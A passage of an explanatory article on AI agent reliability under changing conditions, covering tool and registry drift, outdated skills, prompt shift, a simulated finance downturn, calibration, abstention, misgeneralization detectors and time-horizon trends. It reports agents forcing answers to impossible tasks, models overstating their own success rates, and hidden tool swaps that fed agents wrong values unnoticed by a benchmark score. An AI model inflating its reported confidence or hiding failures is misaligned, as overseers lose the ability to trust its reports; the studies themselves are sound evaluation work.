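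Now suppose that nothing changes for eleven months, and then a new tax rule makes half the invoices unfamiliar overnight. The failure rate jumps from 2% to 11%. The average for the whole year is only 2.75%, and the average for the first eleven months is 2%, the same as it would have been without the new rule.

A long record from a stable period is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If a sudden change has a 5% chance of happening each month, the chance of a full year without one is 0.95¹², or 54%. An agent could pay tens of thousands of invoices in that year, and the company would still know very little about how it handles such a change, because all of those invoices came from the same conditions.

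After a change, an agent may fail because it never learned of the change, in which case looking up current information (retrieval) can help. It may also fail because it didn't prepare, for example by keeping money in reserve, and then looking up the change comes too late to help. Experiments that inject a change into a single task mostly test the first kind of failure. Testing the second requires following an agent for longer.

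### How often tools change

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which programs called servers offer tools. Whoever runs a server can change it at any time.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools' responses change. The researchers sent a fixed set of requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers, then repeated them eleven times over 77 days, keeping every server at the same version. Some tools' responses vary anyway, so they counted a change only if it exceeded the tool's normal variation. Seven of the 59 tools changed.

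The responses of one of the seven tools, which recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, drifted over time. On a scale from 0 for identical responses to 1 for the greatest possible difference, they differed from the original responses by 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 0.67 after 48 days. The difference reached 1.00 on day 55 and stayed there. The responses of three other tools changed once, when the researchers reinstalled their servers, and then held steady. The servers' version numbers had not changed, but the reinstallation had apparently brought in a different version of a library that determines the wording of their error messages. The remaining three tools report the weather, so their responses should change.

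The figure of seven in 59 is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose tools that only read data, and 18 of the tools returned an error for every request, which left little behaviour to compare. But if each tool had a 12% chance of changing within eleven weeks, independently of the others, an agent that relies on five tools would have a 47% chance of encountering at least one change.

In practice, changes are concentrated in a few places, so an average rate can mislead. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the entries in the official list of MCP servers for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. If every change hit a server at random, the share of entries that had changed at least once within n days would be

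1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

This gives 36% after 30 days and 73% after 89 days. The measured shares were 11.9% and 19.1%, because the same servers kept changing. Among servers that Bharti could observe often enough, the most active 5% made 61% of the changes, and three quarters never changed. These are changes to entries in a list, which may not match changes in how the tools behave. Still, an agent's exposure to change probably depends much more on which tools it uses than on the average rate.

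*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that 54.6% of their original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. It also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

Other changes cause silent failures. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents such a change in the tool server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A request to create a project that gave only its name produced a public project in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. If a company returned to version 1.3 after a fault, an agent that relied on the new default would publish the company's code. Reading the tool's current description would reveal this change. But the study also found versions of a tool that behaved differently under the same description,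 so reading it would not reveal the difference.

Chen and colleagues tested how much harm such hidden changes can do. They secretly replaced the tools on four servers with altered copies that had identical descriptions, then gave an agent 16 tasks that used them. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of the tasks. When the researchers added a check that compared each tool's responses with recorded ones before the agent used it, the number fell to 9. In those 9 tasks, the recorded requests didn't trigger the altered behaviour. The benchmark's measure of task success was 100% in every condition, so a company that watched only this score would have missed the problem.

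### Added tools and renamed parameters

In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how much different changes reduce a model's performance when the tools still work as before. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had to call the right tool with the right details in 300 dialogues. The researchers then renamed the tools' parameters, added outdated examples to their descriptions, or added a distractor, meaning an unneeded tool with a similar description.

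| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |
| Outdated examples in descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 points |
| One distractor tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 points |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 points |

Renaming caused a loss of only 0.7 points, or two dialogues out of 300, so it had practically no effect, as in the OpenAgent tests. The distractor caused nearly all of the total loss. However, the model originally had only one tool in each dialogue, so the distractor forced it to choose between tools for the first time. Adding a fifty-first tool to a list of fifty might have a different effect.

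New tools arrive often. *SchemaCaps* (2026) counted 907 added tools across 565 pairs of successive server releases. Tests with larger sets of tools also suggest that additions affect performance. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the code of 123 servers to imitate their real histories. The tasks offered an average of about 26 tools and needed about four calls. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding and modifying tools caused the declines, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference.

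Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair layer, software that checks each call against the tool's current definition before it is sent. If the tool's name or a required detail is missing or wrong, the model gets a list of the errors and the current definition, and tries again. This fixed 19 of the 22 failures that the changes had caused in the dialogues, and 33 of 45 in a second test with more severe changes. A second attempt without this information raised accuracy on the changed dialogues only from 71.3% to 72.7%. The repair layer raised it to 81.3%, and also fixed some mistakes the model had been making before the tools changed.

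The agent failed here because it hadn't taken in the current definition, and retrieval largely solved this. In the second test, showing the model a short, standardised version of the definition at the start raised accuracy under changed conditions from 64% to 81%. But the repair layer can catch only mistakes that are visible in the form of the call, as they were in 20 of the 22 failures in the dialogues and all 45 in the second test. It would miss a correctly formatted request for the wrong supplier's bank details.

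The results also vary between models. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points in the second test, so there was little to repair. Llama-4-Scout often left out the tool's name, and the layer fixed just 1 of its 11 failures. The researchers invented the changes they tested, but nine of the eleven real changes they looked up in two software companies' change logs were of similar kinds.

### Stored procedures that go out of date

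Some agents keep a library of skills, which are written procedures for jobs they do repeatedly. The invoice agent's skill for looking up tax rates might include the address of a government website. If the website moves, the procedure becomes wrong even though nobody has changed it.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, examined 49 real skills for software work and found that 22 relied on at least one thing that was no longer true. It is hard to tell which changes matter. A new version of a program doesn't affect a skill that mentions the old version only in a comment, but it can break one that installs that exact old version.

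To test this, the researchers built DriftBench, a set of 880 cases. In 281, a change breaks the skill, and in 599 nothing relevant has changed. A monitor that checked every address and version number had a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers' own monitor, SkillGuard, first has a language model pick out the details the skill depends on. It raised no false alarms in the 599 harmless cases, but it found at most 76% of the harmful changes in a test where it received a list of what had changed. When it had to find the changes itself, it caught 12 of the 22 outdated skills.

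The model repaired more outdated skills when the prompt included more detail about the problem. Given only a notice that a skill was out of date, the model repaired it in 10% of cases. A plain description of the change raised this to 60%, and a record of which detail had failed, and where, raised it to 78%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a repair usually counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, whether or not the skill then worked.

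The model repaired none of the three skills that needed a new way of logging in. Retrieval can supply a new address or version number, which the model only has to substitute for the old one. A new login method requires different steps, so the agent has to rework the procedure. DriftBench doesn't measure how often outdated skills cause agents to fail at their tasks, so the 22 outdated skills show only how common the problem is.

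### Changes in what users ask

Users' requests also change, even if every tool stays the same. Seegmiller and Preum measured how far real prompts shift between periods, places and groups of users, and tested how these shifts affect a model. They divided their prompts by date into twelve groups of equal size, which they call months. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on prompts from the earlier months and another on prompts up to and including the month of the test. Both copies answered the same new prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

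Across 64 combinations of months and three base models, the copy with older training lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied 16%. It tended to lose more often as the gap grew. For instance, a copy trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% and won 30% of the comparisons on prompts from month 7.

The decline is fairly gentle, but the design may understate it because the up-to-date copy learned from all months so far, not just the latest. In the example, about half of its training prompts came from the same four months as the other copy's, which makes the two copies more alike.

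The losses were far greater when the users changed. Copies trained on one group of users lost 87% of comparisons on another group's prompts and won 2%. Copies trained on prompts from one place lost 88% of comparisons on prompts from another and won 1%. The study's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, combines these results with those for time. It means that copies with mismatched training lost an average of 73% of comparisons, not that their accuracy fell by 73%.

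By the researchers' main measure, prompts differed about as much between user groups as between months, but the loss rate was twice as high between user groups. So a company can't safely estimate the damage from the size of the shift alone. An agent might perform well through years of slow change among its existing users, then do badly in its first week in a new region.

Retrieval would probably help less here than with changed tools. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts were longer and less casual, with more detailed formatting instructions. A database of current facts doesn't teach a model to follow such instructions. Further training on recent requests with good answers might, and so might including them as examples in the model's input, although the study didn't test the latter. When requests drift gradually, the developer has to notice the change. A launch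 in a new region has a known date, so the developer can collect typical requests beforehand, and failures there are mainly due to poor preparation.

### A downturn after good years

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. The company lends money to consumers, starts with $15 million in cash, and fails if its cash falls below zero. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 requests for information and then do one thing: update the accounts, try to raise money, or wait. If investors or lenders agree, the money arrives one to six months later. The wider economy follows real historical data with the dates removed, so an agent can't recognise a particular crisis.

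Only 16% of runs by eleven models lasted the full 132 months. Most of the failures came around months 40 to 60, when the economy turned from favourable to adverse. Before that, models could survive bad management because conditions were good. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct never raised any money, yet its cash grew from $15 million to an average peak of $38.8 million before running out after an average of 38 months. GPT-5.4 waited in 99.1% of months and lasted 43 months on average. Both would probably have looked competent in a test that covered only the first two years.

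Two experienced finance professionals played the same simulation, and both survived. In the first 20 months they built up cash to a peak of more than $150 million, which carried them through the downturn. They rarely tried to raise money, but three quarters of their attempts succeeded, and they spent almost every other month keeping the accounts up to date. The most successful model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived four of its five runs. It also built a large reserve, which peaked at $100.2 million on average. The far larger Qwen3.5-397B survived only one of its five runs.

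Two of the failures Han and colleagues describe in detail had different causes. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position at the start and then relied on increasingly old data, so it didn't learn that conditions had changed. Qwen3.5-397B kept requesting forecasts and market reports throughout, but it still failed to prepare. It had formed an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

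Retrieval could have helped GPT-5.4 detect the downturn once it had begun, but not predict it, because the market reports covered only the past. By the time a downturn shows up in the data, money is harder to raise and may take months to arrive. For example, a company with $10 million that loses $2 million a month will run out in five months, and new funds could take six. The agent therefore has to hold a reserve without knowing when a downturn will come, and this costs something in every good month. Companies face the same problem outside simulations, as the property firm Zillow did when a change in the housing market hurt its business of buying homes at computer-set prices.

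The economy followed the same path in every run, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the downturn. Some of these companies might have run out of money without it. The human comparison group was only two people, and the models date from March 2026 or earlier. But the failures show that surviving 40 good months was poor evidence that an agent could survive the next 20.

### Switching on one difficulty at a time

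*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) examines which kinds of uncertainty reduce agents' performance most. The agents played a grid game in which they had to collect three pieces of a key and leave through a door. In the full version, an agent saw only the squares around it, and some of what it saw was wrong. Certain squares stayed hidden until the agent used energy to reveal them. Hazards spread, the rules for movement and energy use changed every 25 steps, and the agent jumped to another part of the grid every 50 steps. After 100 steps, its actions became less reliable.

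With all of this switched on, Gemini 3 Pro had the best result of any model, winning 50% of games on the smallest grid. The best result on the largest grid was 38%. The models' rankings changed with grid size, and Qwen3-235B won almost no games.

The researchers then tested wrong observations, hidden squares, spreading hazards and sudden jumps one at a time, varying the strength of each. None was the worst for every model. Spreading hazards came closest, since more spreading generally meant fewer wins, although Gemini 3 Pro was fairly stable. GPT-5.2 did much worse with a small or moderate share of hidden squares, while Gemini 3 Pro coped well. Some difficulties seemed to help. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won more games with moderate noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps let it explore the grid without using extra moves.

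These comparisons are weak evidence, because each point comes from only five games. An agent that wins half of its games in the long run would win at least four out of five by luck about 19% of the time. The researchers also didn't test the shifting rules and the agent's declining reliability separately, so the study can't show how much each lowers performance by itself.

Agents in this game could learn relatively easily that something had changed, because a log recorded events such as a shift in the environment. They still had to work out which rules now applied, and they could look up only the current state of nearby squares, which used energy. GPT-5 mini did more of these lookups early on than the other leading models. On the smallest grid, its wins took an average of 23 steps, compared with 35 for GPT-5.2, but it won only 34% of its games, compared with 48% for GPT-5.2. Looking up squares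 early can save steps, but it can't show where a hazard will have spread 30 steps later.

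## Whether an agent can tell when to stop or ask for help

An agent that often fails can still be useful if it hands the doubtful cases to a person. Suppose 100 of the hypothetical company's 1,000 invoices are unfamiliar, so the agent would fail on 38 if it handled them all. If it hands over the 100 unfamiliar invoices, it fails on 18 of the remaining 900, or 2%. If it hands over 100 invoices at random, the person has just as much work, but the agent fails on about 34 of the remaining 900.

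Agents don't reliably stop on their own, and in the OpenAgent tests they forced answers to impossible tasks. The company therefore needs a score that separates doubtful cases from safe ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

The simplest score is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Calibration is how closely these estimates match the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

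In this table, three invented agents handle the same 100 invoices with the same results. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Invoices | Paid correctly | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence | Agent C's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 familiar | 49 | 89% | 98% | 60% |
| 50 unfamiliar | 40 | 89% | 80% | 40% |

Agents A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but agent A states the same confidence for every invoice, so its confidence is useless for deciding which ones to hand over. Agent B states lower confidence for 50 invoices, which include 10 of the 11 failures. Agent C is badly calibrated because its stated confidence is far too low, yet a company that hands over the half of the invoices with the lowest confidence gets the same result as with agent B.

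Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Agent A scores 0.5, and agents B and C each score 0.73.

Poor calibration is easier to repair. Once the company has enough results, it can relabel agent C's 60% as 98% and its 40% as 80%, but no relabelling can help with agent A.

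### Acting on only some of the tasks

Selective action means that the agent attempts a task only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks for help. Two numbers describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of all tasks that the agent attempts.
- Selective error is the share of attempted tasks on which it fails.

With a threshold of 50%, agent B attempts every invoice and fails on 11%. With a threshold of 90%, it attempts half of them and fails on 2%. Agent A can't make this trade, because it attempts every invoice if the threshold is 89% or lower and none if the threshold is higher. The best threshold for agent B depends on what mistakes and human checks cost.

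A confidence threshold chosen in familiar conditions keeps working only if the same level of confidence still corresponds to the same success rate. Suppose a company tests an agent on 1,000 familiar invoices. The agent states at least 90% confidence on 950 of them and fails on about 10 of those. It also fails on 10 of the other 50. The company sets the threshold at 90% and expects a selective error (the error rate on invoices that meet the threshold) of about 1%.

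Then the currency service starts returning an old rate in the usual format. The agent detects nothing unusual, so it still states at least 90% confidence on 950 of the next 1,000 invoices, but it now fails on 180 of those. Coverage is unchanged, while selective error has risen to 19%. A redesigned invoice template might instead lower the agent's confidence on invoices it would have paid correctly. The company would then have to handle most of its invoices by hand for no benefit.

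### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how well agents judge their own work as part of a broader study at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

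- Consistency: whether repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds after a tool fault, a change of data format or a rewording of the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this does.

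The overall score is the average of the first three. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

For each kind of change, robustness is the accuracy after the change divided by the original accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If all its invoices became unfamiliar, the invoice agent would score 80/98, or 0.82, which seems high given that its failure rate would have risen tenfold, from 2% to 20%.

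To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded. If c is this confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − average of (c − y)²

The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, but a complete lack of discrimination may have little effect on it. Agent A in the table above would score 0.902 and agent B 0.910. The separate results for calibration and discrimination are therefore more informative.

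Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults and changed formats. This seems to conflict with the large losses other studies found after a change, but these tests were fairly mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls and, according to the published pseudocode, retried the call up to three times before the agent saw an error. With the stated chances of recovery, only about 2% of calls would have failed after the retries. Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests leave out many of the changes agents meet in practice. Rewording the instructions did more harm than faults or changed formats, especially on GAIA.

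Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about the same or got worse. The next table uses three of Princeton University's pages on individual models: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, and discrimination is AUROC.

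| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

On GAIA, an agent can have better calibration than another but worse discrimination. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the most accurate agent with 79.2% of answers right, a calibration of 0.79 and a discrimination of 0.57. The least accurate agent got 12.9% right, with a calibration of 0.38 but a discrimination of 0.73. This comparison is a little unfair to the more accurate agent, since the few tasks it fails may be the ones where failure is hardest to foresee.

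Some of the improvement in calibration may be a side effect of higher accuracy. If an agent always states 90% confidence, raising its success rate from 20% to 80% cuts its calibration error from 70 percentage points to 10, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested having agents abstain on the tasks where they were least confident. On GAIA, this raised most models' accuracy modestly. On τ-bench, it helped most models no more than abstaining at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The τ-bench result fits poorly with GPT-5.5's discrimination of 0.72, but 26 tasks are too few for precise estimates.

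In late November 2026, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still covered the same 15 models, so its results didn't include the newest models. The most recent it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The study reports robustness and predictability separately, so it doesn't show whether an agent's confidence falls when its conditions change. An agent needs that drop in confidence to judge when to act and when to stop or ask for help.

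### Detectors that missed the moved coin

Software can also check for unfamiliar input directly, for example by measuring how far a situation is from the training data. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this on the CoinRun agent, which runs past the coin when the coin is no longer at the end of the level. They trained a second agent, the expert, on levels with moved coins, and it chose the next action whenever a detector raised an alarm. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

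Five of the detectors used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability it gave to the action it rated most likely. The researchers set the thresholds on the original levels. With a threshold that 20% of steps crossed on those levels, the agent also asked for help in about 20% of steps on the changed levels, so moving the coin hardly affected how often the agent seemed uncertain. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin.

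Two other detectors used Deep-SVDD, which learns what normal data look like and scores how far new data differ from them. One took the game image as input, and the other took the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the detectors based on uncertainty, though the image-based one only barely.

All seven detectors improved the agent's results compared with no help, but none beat asking for help at random moments. Asking at random did about as well as the two Deep-SVDD detectors and clearly better than the other five, probably because it brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

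To test whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two more systems on the changed levels, which a company couldn't normally do in advance. Both did far better than requesting help at random. The one given the game image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

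Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. Going right was enough in training, so the agent didn't need to track the coin. If so, a detector that relies only on this representation couldn't notice that the coin had moved. The image does show the coin, but in very few pixels, and a general measure of distance gives those pixels no extra weight. An invoice detector could likewise flag a new logo but miss one changed digit in an account number.

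### Stated confidence, disagreement and repeated runs

Language models can say how confident they are, but they are usually too confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked another copy of the same model to estimate the chance of success. Copies that reviewed the finished code predicted a success rate of 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (the true rate was 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%). The estimates were also little better than guessing at separating successes from failures, with discrimination scores between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

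Copies that saw the task but no solution did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. When they asked for estimates partway through attempts, confidence fell in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

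Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT, it lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad code, so the estimates were better calibrated but no better at separating good code from bad. Rescaling the original estimates improved calibration even more. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad code, which suggests they found some real faults, but this result is uncertain too.

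Models may predict their limits better when tasks are easier. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Training can improve an agent's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Part of the reward was 1 − (c − y)², the same formula that the Princeton study averages. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

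1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals its true probability of success, p. In a simulated household, training with this reward reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12, without making the agent worse at its tasks. Discrimination in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward, compared with 0.02 for training that rewarded only the correct format.

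The agent had mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For the invoice agent, such training might therefore help it pick out difficult invoices at the start, but help less with noticing that step 6 has gone wrong. Hathidara also found that what looks like foresight can come from simpler cues. In two of three environments, the step number and output length predicted the success of a version trained on recordings better than its trained confidence did.

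Another approach is to ask several models and treat disagreement as a warning. This fails when the models make the same mistake. Before work began on the programming tasks, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study all predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right.

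A company can also run one agent several times and compare the results. This can catch random slips, but an agent that reads the same outdated exchange rate will calculate the same wrong payment every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed on every run. Harmless variation can also cause false alarms, since two fault-free runs in Kraishan's trials often ended differently. The company can repeat only the preparation of a payment, because repeating the transfer would send the money again.

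### A theory of when to stop

These detectors have no guarantee of working after a change. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proves such a guarantee for agents that learn by imitating an expert. It holds however the results of the agent's actions change, as long as the expert still follows the same rule for choosing actions.

The learner gets two sets of recordings of an expert. The first set, from the familiar environment, shows the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took, while the second, from the changed environment, shows only the situations. For the invoice agent, the second set could be screen recordings of an accountant using the new software, without the keystrokes.

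The algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions.
2. Choose one of these policies to act.
3. Use the recordings from the changed environment to choose a small group of the other policies as validators.
4. Follow the acting policy until a validator would do something different, then stop.

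For example, suppose the acting policy selects the last number on an invoice as the amount to pay, and a validator selects the amount marked as due. If an invoice has a phone number at the bottom, the agent stops because the two selections differ.

The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, but which one is unknown. The learner therefore needs validators that rarely flag a problem later than any given candidate would. Goel and colleagues proved that a group of 20, chosen partly at random, flags problems too late in at most 5% of the recordings on average, whichever candidate is the expert's. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task.

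The resulting policy has two guarantees. In the familiar environment, it rarely stops. In the changed one, it does almost as well as the expert up to the point where it stops. With n recordings from each environment and |Π| candidate policies, the share of familiar attempts in which it stops is at most

6 × √(6k × ln|Π| / n)

The same limit applies to its extra cost in the changed environment, as a share of the largest possible cost. k is 7 for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. Halving the limit takes four times as many recordings. With a million candidate policies, a 5% limit would require about 8.4 million recordings from each environment. This is a worst-case figure, and the researchers' experiments used only 30 recordings with actions.

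The drawback of this safety is that the agent may stop unnecessarily, when the acting policy is right and the validator is wrong. The theory strictly limits stops only in the familiar environment. In the changed one, the limit allows more stops the more the expert's situations differ between the two environments. If the expert meets no situations common to both, the agent may stop on every attempt.

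Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments, with the expert taking over when the learner stopped. They set the threshold for stopping using only the familiar environment, aiming for stops in at most 5% of attempts. The table shows how much these handovers closed the gap between the unaided learner and the expert after the environment changed.

| Environment | Change | Gap closed | Stops in familiar conditions |
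|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor power cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

These results are for the learner and the expert working together. A rule that handed control to the expert at the first step of every changed attempt would close the whole gap, so the percentages don't measure how much work the learner saved. The more elaborate way of choosing validators made a clear difference only for the pendulum. In the other four environments, stopping when enough of the candidate policies disagreed worked about as well.

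It mattered more that the validators could disagree at all. In one version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every recorded situation, and policies trained on those recordings never disagreed, so the agent never stopped. For BipedalWalker, validators trained in the ordinary way closed 16% of the gap, while validators also trained to disagree in the changed situations closed 51%. An agent can also stop too late. With one version of the Space Invaders expert, a late handover led to worse results than letting the learner continue.

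The theory assumes that the expert's rule stays the same, so it doesn't cover some important changes. If a tax rate changes, for example, the old recordings support the wrong action, and every validator may agree with it. Goel and colleagues extend the theory to experts who behave differently in the two environments, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows. The guarantee also only compares the agent with the expert. If the accountant would also miss an outdated exchange rate, the agent can pay the wrong amount without stopping and still meet the guarantee.

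## Whether stronger models and more varied training remove the problem

An agent that rarely got into difficulty would seldom need to stop or ask for help. Optimists expect progress in AI to produce such agents in two ways.

One is broad training. Training a model on more kinds of software, documents and mishaps leaves fewer situations that are new to it. If 10% of invoices are unfamiliar, the hypothetical invoice agent fails on 3.8% of all invoices. If broader training makes nine tenths of those unfamiliar invoices familiar, the rate falls to 2.18%, even if the agent does no better on the rest.

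The other is investigation. An employee who finds that the "amount due" field has disappeared will look around the screen, read the release notes or ask a colleague. A capable agent can do the same without training on that particular change, because many changes call for the same investigative skill. If investigation cut failures on unfamiliar invoices from 20% to 4%, the overall failure rate would be 2.2% with a tenth of the invoices still unfamiliar.

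Agents already seem to have much of the ability they need to adapt. In the AGNI tests, telling them what had changed closed about 72% of the adaptation gap on one set of tasks. Some of the worst results in earlier experiments came from small or old models, such as the 2024 model in the OpenAgent study, and stronger models may do better.

### Tasks of up to 27 hours

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the coding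 and optimisation tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Longer horizons should also mean fewer failures on short tasks. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, raising its half-life from 2.7 to 27 hours would cut its failure rate on one-hour tasks from 23% to 2.5%. The constant rate is only a rule of thumb, but the failure rate would almost certainly fall.

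Long software tasks also tend to involve surprises, such as a missing library or a test that fails for no obvious reason. An agent that finishes a day's work has probably investigated and fixed several such problems. This supports the optimistic case only indirectly, because METR doesn't compare each task with a version in which something has changed.

The time horizon trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

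A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those taking 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The growth since March 2025 started from tasks of about an hour, above the range where difficulty barely changes, so it probably reflects a real gain in ability.

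The gains are less certain on tasks unlike METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may still be improving on such tasks, even though they do them poorly.

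Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a likely reason for the difference. It found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Developers have targeted these fields, and automatic checking makes reinforcement learning much easier. If that is the reason, progress has been fastest where models are trained most heavily, which fits the idea that broad training makes unfamiliar situations familiar. It is weaker evidence about situations that training has not covered.

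Horizons look shorter in companies' internal work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at a required success rate of 80%. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Those estimates involve extrapolation from a general index of AI capabilities, and real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so the ratios don't measure the effect of unfamiliarity. They are still a reason not to assume that a 27-hour horizon applies to office work.

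### A farm with different weather and soil

A language model's general knowledge can help a great deal when conditions change. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) had two systems manage a simulated wheat field for a 241-day season. Each day, each system received measurements of the weather, soil and crop, and could add water, add one of three nutrients, or do nothing.

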